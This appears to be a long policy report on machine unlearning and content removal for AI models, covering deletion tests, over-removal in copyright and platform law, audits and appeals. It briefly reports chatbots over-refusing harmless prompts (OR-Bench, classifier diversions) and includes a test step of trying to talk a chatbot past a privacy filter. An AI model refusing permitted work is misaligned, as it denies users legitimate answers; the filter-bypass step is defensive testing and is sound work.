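A membership test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular document, usually from how well the model predicts the text. Testers compare documents the model should have forgotten with documents it has never seen. They often report an AUC, which measures how well the test separates the two groups. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, which many researchers interpret as successful forgetting. Values near 0 or 1 mean the test separates the groups easily.

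Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested that reading on models that had certainly not trained on the documents in question. They gave two small language models extra training on 1,000 documents, then repeated the training from the same starting point with 200 of the documents left out. With scientific abstracts, the AUC was 0.47 for both retrained models, as it should be. With books, it was 0.12 and 0.26, so a tester would have wrongly concluded that the deletion had failed.

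The comparison was probably at fault, because the "unseen" books came from a different collection. When the researchers replaced them with unused books from the same collection, one model's AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They ran this check only on that model and only after seeing the problem, but it shows how easily a poor comparison can produce a false result.

An AUC near 0.5 can also mean that unlearning has wrecked the model. Gulati and Wunder therefore added a measure of whether the change hit its target:

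shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) ÷ (loss after retraining − loss before)

The retraining loss is always the loss on the documents to be forgotten. Suppose the model's average loss on them was 1.0 before unlearning and would be 2.0 after retraining. If unlearning raises it to 1.6, the shift is 0.6. To pass, a model needed a shift of at least 0.5 on the forgotten documents and a shift of no more than 0.2 in either direction on the documents it should keep. Its AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, could rise by at most 10%.

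In the main test, with scientific abstracts, the retrained model passed in all three runs. The researchers also tried three approximate unlearning methods at various settings, and no setting passed in all three runs. Four of the seven gradient-ascent settings had an average AUC in the passing range, but they raised perplexity on the retained documents at least twelvefold. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares eleven methods at three model sizes, and none succeeded at forgetting while also preserving other knowledge, resisting membership tests and producing evidence that a requester could verify.

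These results favour retraining, but they don't mean a provider must retrain for every request. Gulati and Wunder use retraining to calibrate the test. A provider could retrain a few small models, confirm that its test detects real deletion, and then use the test to check removal methods that need less computation.

### Three hundred requests in a row

Most experiments remove everything at once, but providers receive new requests all the time. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 successive requests, while earlier studies had usually tested fewer than ten. At the rate Google received delisting requests in 2024, 300 would arrive in about 15 hours.

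The researchers used GPT-4o to write short texts containing personal, copyrighted or harmful material, trained several models on them, and then had the models forget some of the texts, one request at a time. Their system, FIT, skips repetitive material, applies a gentler or stronger method depending on the request, and changes only a quarter of the model's layers. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 300 requests.

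| Method | Forgetting score | General knowledge | Common sense | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, never trained on the texts to be forgotten | 1.00 | 66.0% | 70.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 24.4% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.55 | 62.2% | 68.1% | 47.1% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.12 | 58.4% | 58.5% | 50.8% |
| FIT | 0.73 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 57.0% |

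The forgetting score measures how closely the model's behaviour on the removed texts matches that of a reference model that never saw them. The score falls if the model remembers too much or does worse on those texts than the reference model. After gradient ascent, the model did no better than guessing on the two multiple-choice tests and solved none of the maths problems.

FIT preserved general ability much better, but its forgetting score fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300. With FIT, a larger model, Qwen3 14B, scored 74.3% in maths, compared with 84.8% for the reference model. The texts were artificial and the models had only recently learned them, so real requests could be harder.

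A provider should compare each new version with the last fully trained model as well as with the version before the latest request. A loss of 0.1 percentage points would pass almost any check on a single request, but 300 such losses add up to 30 points.

### What brings the material back

Sometimes the provider brings back material it removed. It may crawl the web again and collect a page it deleted from the old dataset, or build the next model from a copy saved before the removal. It may also launch a new product without connecting the filter. The record of erasures that the EDPB recommends for restored backups would help if staff applied it to every new dataset, model and product. For copyrighted works, the record can hold fingerprints.

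Routine updates can also affect test results. Gulati and Wunder trained a model on 200 new documents without deleting anything, and this produced a shift of 0.13 on the scientific abstracts. When they applied the same update to a retrained model, the shift fell from 1 to 0.91. Staff should therefore repeat their tests after each update, but a small change in the results doesn't prove that the removed material is returning.

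Providers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Compression can partly undo unlearning, perhaps because it rounds away the small changes unlearning makes to the weights. Xu and colleagues found that the unlearning method FIT withstood compression better than the other methods they tested. A provider should still test the compressed model that users receive.

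The provider has less control once other companies have the weights. A bank might adapt a model for its staff and pass the result to a contractor, who combines it with another model. Grasshoff and colleagues explain that companies in such a chain usually know only their immediate neighbours. If the original developer sends the bank corrected weights, the bank's adapted model doesn't change until the bank repeats the adaptation on the new version, and the contractor then has to combine the models again.

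Article 19 of the GDPR requires a provider to tell the companies that received its weights about any erasure or correction. The person whose data was involved can ask who those companies are, and CNIL wants the provider to send them the updated model.

Grasshoff and colleagues note that for published weights, the duty to inform others applies only to erasure. Someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted murderer, should therefore ask for the false statement to be erased as well as corrected if the model's weights are public.

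Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software. Updates would reach only people who leave the mechanism on and can download many gigabytes each time, and they wouldn't repair models that others had already built from the old weights.

### A test plan for one phone number

Suppose Sanne Visser, a midwife in Utrecht, complains that a chatbot gives out her private mobile number, which a choir printed in a newsletter in 2016. The provider grants her request. It adds a filter for private contact details, stops the chatbot from retrieving the newsletter, and will delete the number from the data before it next trains a model from scratch. Her practice's public number should stay available.

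Staff write the test plan before they change anything. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of unlearning, recommend setting thresholds in advance and requiring a pass on every route by which the information could return. If staff skip a route, they can't claim that the information won't return that way. The thresholds below are examples, and a provider would have to choose its own.

| Test | Result that counts as failure |
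|---|---|
| Ask for her number in 30 wordings, 10 times each | The private number appears once, in any format |
| Give the private number and ask whose it is, 300 times | Her name appears once |
| Supply the newsletter's opening, and try to talk the chatbot past the filter | The private number appears once |
| Repeat the questions with web search on | The private number appears, or the chatbot cites the newsletter |
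| With the filter off, rank her number against 100 random ones in 30 wordings | After the new training, her number comes first more than twice |
| Ask for the practice's number and run a general ability test | The practice's number disappears, or the score is more than one point below that of the last fully trained model |

The prompts in the first test must not contain any digits of her number, because those would give the model part of the answer. Staff leave out the membership test because it compares groups of documents and provides little evidence about one number in one newsletter.

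Before the change, the chatbot gives the private number in 84 of the 300 answers to the first test. Staff need this baseline because a clean result afterwards would mean little if the prompts had never produced the number. If all 300 answers are clean after the change, staff can be about 95% confident that these prompts produce the number less than 1% of the time. A model that revealed it in 1% of answers would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of giving 300 clean ones. Users may think of better prompts, so staff add any that appear in later complaints to the test.

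Staff test the chatbot, the service for business customers, the older model that some customers still use, and a compressed version that runs on phones. The first three pass with the filter on. The phone version gives the number 11 times because it works offline and has no filter. The removal has failed for that version, and the provider has to update the app or withdraw it. When staff test with the filter off, they find that the number is still in the weights of every version. They record this but don't yet count it as a failure, because the provider has promised to delete the number only at the next training.

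Staff repeat the tests after every change to the model, filter or search index. When the new model is ready, they switch the filter off and get 300 clean answers, but Visser's number comes first in 9 of the 30 ranking tests. Chance alone would put it first in about one wording in a hundred, so the deletion has failed. A search of the training data finds a second copy of the newsletter in a web archive that the provider had collected since her request. The provider keeps the filter on, deletes the second copy and repeats the tests on the following model, without Visser having to complain again.

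An insurer also holds a copy of the old weights, which it has adapted for its call centre. The provider tells the insurer about the erasure and sends it the new version, the general filter for contact details, and instructions for the tests. Until the insurer has rebuilt its assistant and reported the results, staff mark that copy as untested. The provider had also published the weights of an earlier model, and when it tests its own copy, it finds the number. The provider replaces the download and posts a notice asking users to update, but it can't test the copies that people already have. Staff should tell Visser which versions passed and that her number may remain in those copies.

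## Measuring and limiting over-removal

The test plan for Sanne Visser's private number included a check that the chatbot still gave out her practice's public number. Without that check, the provider could have hidden both numbers and passed every test of forgetting. Over-removal means removing or suppressing something that should have stayed available. Critics of removal regimes have predicted it for more than 20 years, mostly by reasoning from what a service stands to lose. Evidence of over-removal is fairly strong for copyright notices, mixed for other kinds of request, and thin for AI models.

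### Why a service removes when in doubt

A host that can't tell whether a complaint is valid protects its own finances by removing the item whenever:

chance the claim is valid × liability for ignoring a valid claim > value of the item to the host

If a host risks the US statutory maximum of $150,000 in damages over a video worth $1 to it, its financial interest is to remove the video whenever the chance that the complaint is valid exceeds 1 in 150,000, or about 0.0007%. The host would therefore do best to grant every complaint, even if it thought nearly all of them were baseless.

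Using the maximum overstates the risk, because courts can award as little as $750 per work in an ordinary case and most owners never sue. But the conclusion holds even if the expected liability is much lower. If only one ignored valid complaint in 1,000 led to the maximum award, the expected liability for ignoring a valid complaint would be $150, and the threshold would rise to 0.67%. The host would still remove a video even when it was 99% sure that the complaint was wrong.

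The host also has no financial reason to check whether a complaint is valid. A review can save at most the $1 that the video is worth to the host, so if ten minutes of staff time costs $5, the host loses money on every review even if all the complaints are false. The video may be worth far more to its maker or potential viewers, but the host doesn't bear their loss.

The Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling reduced the liability in this calculation by protecting services that merely know about infringement. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) reads the decision as covering social media and content platforms as well as internet access companies. If the ruling cut the expected liability from $150 to $15, the threshold would rise to about 6.7%. The host could then ignore obviously baseless claims, but it would still remove doubtful items.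 Spending $5 to review a $1 video would still lose money.

A penalty for wrongful removal would change the calculation much more. Suppose a host expected to pay $100 each time it removed something lawful and $150 each time it ignored a valid claim. It would then remove the video only if the claim had at least a 40% chance of being valid. It would also have a reason to pay for the $5 review.

### What researchers found in copyright notices

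In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months and held by Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Most of the requests concerned Google's web search. The sample contained 1,827 requests, according to the entry *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* in Copyright Evidence, a catalogue of copyright research. The lead researchers and a team of graduate students at Berkeley's law school reviewed the sample by hand.

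All the requests in the sample appeared to be automated, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the material the sender wanted removed was not the work the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million such errors in the full set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had adequately identified the work or the offending material, and about 7% raised a question of fair use. Some senders' software was still targeting sites that had closed.

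These faults differ in seriousness. A mismatched work is a mistake, a fair use question could be decided either way, and a request to delist a dead page harms nobody. The 4% figure is therefore a better estimate of clear errors than the 30% figure, which is the share of requests that deserved a closer look.

A separate sample of 1,732 requests concerned Google's image search, where senders were mostly individuals and small businesses acting for themselves. Urban and colleagues had serious doubts about 70% of these. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Without them, the questionable share falls to about 36%, which is still higher than for the automated requests, so replacing software with people would not, by itself, make notices more accurate.

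Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* correctly objects that news reports presented the 30% as the rate for all takedown requests, although the sample consisted mainly of notices to Google. Random error in a sample this size is only about two percentage points, but a larger sample from the same archive would not show what other hosts receive. Most of the services that Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed still got relatively few notices and had people read them. Google helped pay for the research, and the researchers disclosed this and stated that Google had no say in the methods or results.

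The study also measured removal requests, not actual removals. Google rejects some requests, so a faulty notice doesn't always cause over-removal. To measure over-removal, researchers have to send complaints whose correct outcome they already know.

### Sending complaints as a test

CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, lists two experiments from 2004 among the key studies of over-enforcement. In one, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch hosting companies. She then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights, and seven of the companies took the text down.

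In the other experiment, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider, then complained on behalf of a fictitious foundation. The British provider removed it almost immediately. The American provider asked for the declarations that section 512 requires, including one under penalty of perjury, and the researchers went no further. The two experiments tested only a dozen companies, all more than 20 years ago, but they suggest that an unsupported complaint was often enough to get material removed, and that asking for a formal declaration can stop some false complaints.

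In a more recent experiment, from 2024, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, according to Techopedia. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within about a day, but none of the others in more than three weeks. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, cites the study as evidence that legal pressure matters.

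The result fits the calculation above, since X could lose its safe harbour by ignoring a copyright notice, while ignoring a nudity report then carried no comparable penalty. It also shows that a platform can remove too much and too little at the same time. American copyright law doesn't protect pictures made entirely by a machine, so the complaints X accepted may have been legally weaker than those it ignored. A low overall removal rate therefore doesn't prove that a service is careful with lawful material.

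### When the feared mass deletion did not appear

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) put similar pressure on social networks to remove posts such as threats and incitement to hatred. From January 2018, large networks had to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million, but the act set no fine for deleting lawful posts. Critics expected the networks to delete almost everything reported to them.

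According to their own reports for the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of roughly 215,000 reported items, and Twitter removed about 11% of some 265,000. Facebook, whose complaint form was hard to find, counted only 1,704 reported posts and removed 362 of them. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints. The government's evaluation in 2020 found no solid evidence of widespread over-removal.

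One reason may be that the fines punished a network for systematic failures, not for a single wrong decision. The liability for any one post was therefore small, even though the maximum fine was enormous. European delisting looks similar. The GDPR also allows very large fines, but a single refusal made in good faith is unlikely to bring one, and Google has refused to delist almost half of the links it has ruled on.

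However, these refusal rates can't show whether the removals were correct. YouTube could have rejected 73% of reports and still deleted thousands of lawful videos in response to the other 27%. The networks also checked reported posts against their own rules first, so they often removed a post without deciding whether it was illegal.

A 2024 study by the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, looked at comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels. Its legal assessors judged more than 98% of the deleted German comments to be lawful. This doesn't show that NetzDG caused the deletions, because authors and page owners can delete comments too, and a network may ban spam or insults that the law permits. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare similar comments with and without the 24-hour duty. The EU's Digital Services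 Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, so that comparison is no longer possible with new German posts.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The American Take It Down Act covers the kind of image that X left online in the 2024 experiment. According to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the law, platforms have had to remove intimate images shared without consent, whether real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request since 19 May 2026. They must also remove known identical copies within that time. The FTC puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a platform expected to pay that every time it ignored a valid request, it would be financially better off removing an image worth $1 to it whenever the chance that the request was valid exceeded about 1 in 53,000.

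Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, by the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, describes how few safeguards the act has against over-removal. The act does not require platforms to let uploaders appeal or to restore pictures, whereas a counter-notice under section 512 can require restoration. It sets no penalty for bad-faith requests, and it protects platforms that remove images that turn out to be lawful. Platforms also can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, a problem copyright reviewers usually don't face.

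Pfefferkorn worries about false requests against sex workers who publish their own images, against trans people and against political speech. The worry about political speech has some basis, since Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* quotes President Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." But Pfefferkorn also expects the act to help many victims, who fear that anyone looking them up will find the images.

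Speed is easier to justify for intimate images than for copyright. An intimate image can spread to thousands of people while a reviewer investigates, and removing it later won't undo that. Taking down a lawful picture for a week usually does less damage. This is a good argument for removing first and checking afterwards, but the act requires only the removal, so a platform that wants to limit mistakes has to add the check itself.

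Early enforcement has focused on platforms that do too little. Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. Indicator checked 16 platforms and found some way to report a deepfake on all but Apple's App Store, though Bluesky required an account. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act is US Law* adds that confusing policies and account requirements can stop victims from reporting images. According to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates expect it will take court cases to make companies comply properly.

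The FTC later warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no removal process. NCOSE, a campaign group that had lobbied for the act, reports the first seizures of website domains under it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. In September the FTC was still inviting complaints about images that remained online after 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

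The FTC's complaint site accepts reports that a platform ignored a valid request or offers no way to make one. A complaint from a photographer whose lawful picture was removed fits neither category. The complaints will therefore reveal under-removal but almost nothing about over-removal, however many the agency collects.

The NO FAKES Act, a proposed American law on AI-generated imitations of people, would create a similar imbalance. The digital rights group EFF says each unauthorised copy would carry a $5,000 penalty. It also says a person whose lawful work was removed would have to go to court within 14 days to defend it, whereas section 512 leaves the rightsholder to sue. EFF thinks platforms would find it harder to recognise a false notice about an imitation than a false copyright notice.

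### What a model loses besides the target

An AI provider has even less to gain from keeping one disputed answer. A chatbot may earn a fraction of a cent from a question about Martin Keller's conviction, and the user who gets a vague reply probably won't complain. But removing one answer can damage many others, so the provider also has to test the model on questions that nobody asked it to block.

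Blocking a name, as ChatGPT did with "David Mayer", also blocks answers about other people who share it. Counting those people gives a rough idea of the possible damage, but a test is more useful. Before adding a filter for Maria Huber, staff could find 50 other people with that name in public sources, write two questions about each, and ask all 100 questions with the filter off and on. A filter aimed only at the false fraud claim should leave nearly all the answers unchanged, while a block on the name would fail the test immediately.

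Unlearning damages related knowledge, and researchers can measure how much. In the MAGE test on famous people, the model lost about 0.83 points of neighbouring knowledge for each point it was meant to lose. The ratio may be lower for a private individual, because facts about famous people overlap with many other facts. Even so, the measured ratio is far too high for a provider to assume that unlearning affects only the person who requested it.

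A general ability test can miss this damage. A model might score as well as before on mathematics and reading while losing most of what it knew about the company where Keller worked. Xu and colleagues therefore separate "utility", the model's retained abilities, from "specificity", the preservation of unrelated information, and require a removal to meet a limit on each.

For requests about capabilities, the most common loss is probably that the model refuses to answer a harmless question. In *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui and colleagues collected 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are not, and tested 32 models on them or a harder subset. Models that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The models are now old, and the pattern doesn't prove that every developer must accept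 the same trade-off.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that careful work can reduce over-removal. After the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifiers, the classifiers let through about 17 of every 20 requests they would previously have diverted. If the mix of questions stayed roughly the same, those earlier diversions were unnecessary by the company's later standard. Users' complaints could reveal some of them because biologists knew that Claude had turned them away, whereas someone who receives an answer with one fact missing has no such sign that anything was removed.

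Any provider can run a simple before-and-after test on questions close to the target:

collateral loss = correct answers lost after the change ÷ correct answers before it

For Keller, the questions might cover the company's collapse, its other directors and unrelated pension cases. If the model answers 160 of 200 correctly before the change and no longer answers 16 of those correctly afterwards, the collateral loss is 10%. Some answers vary by chance, so staff should also run the unchanged model twice. If it misses four of the 160 on the second run, about 2.5 of the 10 percentage points are probably ordinary variation. Staff should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because the two need different fixes.

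Filters allow a more direct check. The provider can run a new filter on real traffic for a day, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything, and have staff read a random sample. For an urgent request about a home address, the filter has to start blocking at once, but staff can still sample the answers it blocks. The sample will contain private conversations, so the provider should remove users' identities and delete the sample after the check. Unlearning leaves no such record of lost answers, which is another reason to prefer a filter when either would satisfy the requester.

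### Checking 400 granted requests

These tests measure the effects of a remedy. A provider also needs to know how often it grants requests it should refuse. Suppose it granted 50,000 requests last year. An auditor draws 400 of them at random, and experienced reviewers decide each one again from the original evidence. They conclude that the provider should have refused 24.

The estimated error rate is 24 ÷ 400, or 6%. Because another random sample would give a slightly different result, the auditor calculates a 95% margin of error:

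margin = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023

The true rate of wrongly granted requests is probably between 3.7% and 8.3%, or about 1,800 to 4,200 requests. Halving the margin of error would require reviewing four times as many cases. At ten minutes each, 400 reviews take about 67 hours, so even a small provider could complete one such audit a year.

Complaints from refused requesters can only reveal requests that the provider should have granted, so they can't be used to detect over-removal. When a provider wrongly grants a request, the requester is satisfied, and the people who lost access to the answer usually don't know it existed. A provider that granted every request would receive no complaints from refused requesters, and would therefore appear to make no mistakes by that measure.

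Relying on complaints can also make over-removal worse over time, because staff learn from successful complaints to grant similar requests but never learn from complaints when to refuse one. The random audit corrects this by showing them which requests they should have refused.

The reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked 3% of correct decisions as errors, they would add about 11 false errors to this sample, nearly half of the 24. A third person should settle each disagreement. The auditor should also mix in some refused requests and hide the original decisions, so that reviewers don't know what result to expect. The refused requests also let the provider estimate under-removal. It needs both estimates to tell whether a stricter rule reduces errors or only replaces one kind with the other.

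The average can hide a serious problem in one category. The 24 errors might be spread like this:

| Type of granted request | Checked | Wrongly granted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact details | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Old convictions | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Everything else | 40 | 6 | 15% |

Here staff handle requests about contact details well but grant far too many about convictions. With only 60 cases, the margin of error for convictions is about 11 percentage points either way, so the next audit should include more conviction requests. The auditor must weight the results by each category's share of all granted requests, or the extra conviction requests will make the overall error rate look too high.

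For each correctly granted request, reviewers should also check whether the remedy was too broad. The provider may have been right to stop a false claim about Maria Huber but wrong to block her name to do it. If the audit form covers only whether the request deserved to succeed, reviewers will record that block as a correct decision.

An audit only helps if the provider acts on it. The provider should reverse the 24 wrong decisions where it can, then look for the same mistake among the unsampled requests. If the fault lies in the guidance on convictions, staff should reopen every request they decided under that guidance. Urban and colleagues recommend that services that process notices automatically do routine spot checks and use software that flags questionable notices for human review. A provider can use the audit's findings to decide which requests the software should flag.

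Regulators could use the same sample to charge the provider for over-removal. To make each wrongful removal cost the provider $100 on average, they would have to charge $12,500 for each error the audit found, because the auditor sees only one granted request in 125. The total for the 24 errors would be $300,000. The provider would then have a financial reason to spend ten minutes on a doubtful request before granting it. Regulators would also have to charge for wrongful refusals, or the provider could avoid the removal charge by refusing requests from people like Sanne Visser.

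## Giving notice, hearing appeals and outside review

An audit can show a provider how often it hides too much, but the people who lost an answer have no say in it. The older regimes differ widely in how far people harmed by a removal can contest it. Uploaders can answer a copyright takedown notice, and platform users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body, but the publisher of a page that Google has delisted may never hear about it. AI providers can borrow from all of these regimes, but they have to work out who is harmed when a model forgets something.

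### Counter-notices

An uploader can contest a removal on YouTube by filing a counter-notice that gives an address and explains why they may use the material. YouTube checks it and forwards it to the claimant, who has 10 business days to show that they have started legal action. If they don't, YouTube restores the video. Fewer than 1% of counter-notices from the second half of 2023 led to a lawsuit, so an uploader whose counter-notice passes YouTube's check will usually get the video back.

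Few removals lead to a counter-notice that reaches the claimant. In the same period, uploaders contested 7.5% of removals made through YouTube's public web form, and under 2% of those from two tools with more limited access. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of all counter-notices to claimants. It rejects those that lack something the law requires, such as an address, or that give a reason with no legal weight, such as "I gave credit to the copyright owner". If the 21.4% rate held for web-form removals, only about 16 in every 1,000 led to a counter-notice that reached the claimant. In 2025, uploaders contested a larger share of web-form removals, 9.9% or just over 267,000, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

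Many uploaders don't contest a removal because it was right, but others have good reasons to avoid the procedure even when it was wrong. An anonymous critic has to give an address to the company they criticised, and risks a lawsuit they can't afford to defend. The video also stays offline during the wait, which makes the remedy almost useless for news. EFF argues that video makers depend so heavily on YouTube for their audience that they avoid anything that might endanger their accounts. EFF isn't neutral, since it campaigns against compulsory filters, but the fear is reasonable because three copyright strikes can end a channel.

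Samantha Shokin, a musician, got her video back only after a reporter stepped in. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that Media Nov ignored Shokin but dropped the claim within minutes of an email from 404 Media. The company said the video had no views, although it had 125,000.

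Other creators complain publicly themselves. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyses 135 videos about copyright enforcement on YouTube and finds that public complaints are one of the main ways creators challenge a platform. Such complaints work best for people who already have an audience.

### Disputes over automatic claims

Most copyright claims on YouTube don't involve a takedown notice. YouTube's fingerprinting system, Content ID, makes them automatically. In 2025 it made 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than the year before, on behalf of 4,454 rightsholders. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of these claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes, down from 70% in 2024. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time.

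The claimant judges the dispute and has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim. If they do nothing, the claim lapses. If they reinstate it, the uploader can appeal. An uploader whose video is blocked can sometimes appeal without disputing the claim first. After an appeal, the claimant has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, a valid removal request takes the video down and puts a strike on the channel. The uploader's remaining option on YouTube is then a counter-notice.

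The 67% success rate means that about 8.7 million claims ended after uploaders disputed them. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of all claims are wrong, because uploaders choose which ones to dispute and some claims lapse only because the rightsholder didn't respond. The low dispute rate doesn't show that the other claims were right either. Rightsholders usually take the advertising revenue and leave the video up, which gives many uploaders little reason to object. In the second half of 2023, uploaders did not appeal 94% of the disputes they had lost, although more than half of all appeals succeeded.

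YouTube has recently extended its dispute process to requests about people. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) describes how uploaders can dispute the blocking of a video over a claim about an AI-generated likeness. The block carries no strike, which removes one of the main deterrents to disputing it.

An AI provider should copy the deadline that ends a claim when the claimant doesn't respond, but it should not let the claimant judge the dispute. If a lyrics filter blocks a request from a choir director who has a licence, the provider can check the licence itself. It should not leave this to Ines Falk's publisher, because the publisher may have no interest in answering the director's email.

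### Telling website owners

Google used to tell website owners when it delisted one of their pages, giving the page's address but not the requester's name. These notices helped publishers catch mistakes. In July 2014, for example, Google restored links to several Guardian articles after the newspaper complained. But a journalist could often guess who had made the request, and could then write a new article about it that would appear in searches for the same name.

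The EU's data protection authorities found no legal basis for routinely telling publishers about delistings in their 2014 guidelines, but accepted that a search engine might contact a publisher before deciding a difficult case. In March 2020 Sweden's authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, mainly because it had not properly delisted two results. The authority also ordered Google to stop telling website owners about delistings. It argued that an owner could move the page to a new address, where the delisting would no longer apply, and that a warning about the practice on Google's request form might discourage people from applying. A Stockholm court reduced the fine to 52 million kronor later that year.

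The Swedish argument is convincing when the request concerns an embarrassing forum post with no public value, but weaker when it concerns a finance director's conviction, because the newspaper may know something the reviewer doesn't. A publisher that gets no notice can object only if it happens to discover the delisting. Asking the publisher a narrow question before the decision, such as whether it has corrected the article, provides most of the benefit of notice and reveals less. The question will still point to the requester if the article names only one person, so a reviewer should ask it only when the answer could change the result.

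### Reasons, complaint and outside body

The Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post to tell the user why and how to challenge the decision. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. The user can also go to court or to a dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent. Someone who reported a post that the platform refused to remove has the same rights, so a dispute body can correct both over-removal and under-removal.

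The internal stage handles by far the most cases. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports European Commission figures that users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, without a judge or outside reviewer. An AI provider could introduce this stage immediately by having a different member of staff review each contested decision.

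The Commission also counted more than 1,800 cases before outside bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The bodies' own reports show many more cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, but not about copyright. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received over 24,000 disputes, accepted 12,400 and made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

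In 72% of those decisions the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. In the nearly 3,000 cases where it saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for posts platforms removed and 63% for posts they left up. These figures don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people are more likely to pursue a case they think they can win.

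Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that anything changes, because platforms have to engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to obey them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which benefits if platforms cooperate more, but the Meta figures don't make it look effective.

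In 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, the platform changed its decision after seeing the complaint, before anyone ruled on it. This finding may be more useful to AI providers, because a company can correct some errors just by reviewing the decision again, and the threat of outside review gives it a reason to do so.

Meta's Oversight Board works almost the opposite way, choosing a small number of appeals, studying them at length and publishing its reasons. It can't help most people who appeal, but it can uncover a problem that affects many of them, as it did when it obtained the London police's figures on drill music. Its decision on a particular post binds Meta, but its wider policy recommendations do not. Meta created and funded the Board, and the trust that administers it also gave Appeals Centre Europe its founding grant, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What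 we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*.

### Who loses an answer when a model forgets

The source's publisher can't always be counted on to oppose a removal request, because it often has other aims. The publisher Like Company, for example, went to court because Google's chatbot was using its articles, so it was unlikely to argue that a chatbot should keep using one. When a fact is stored in a model's weights, the provider may not know whom to ask. In the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explains that its training data has no index, like a search engine's, for finding material about a particular person. OpenAI can search for an email address, but this won't find every passage about its owner.

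A filter that is too broad blocks answers about other people who share the requester's name. OpenAI limits this risk by acting only on details it can verify as relating uniquely to the requester, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). But this often prevents people with common names from getting anything corrected or deleted, which the Canadian regulators criticised.

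Users have the most direct interest, but an investor who asks about Martin Keller can't defend that interest unless they notice that Keller's conviction is missing. The wider public includes people who have not asked yet, such as someone Keller approaches for money in three years.

### Giving the absent side a voice

The easiest measure is a notice to users. On most European searches for a person's name, Google shows a notice that it may have removed some results under data protection law, whether or not it has. A chatbot could add a similar notice to answers about named people. The notice would have to appear even when nothing had been filtered, or it would identify the people who had made requests.

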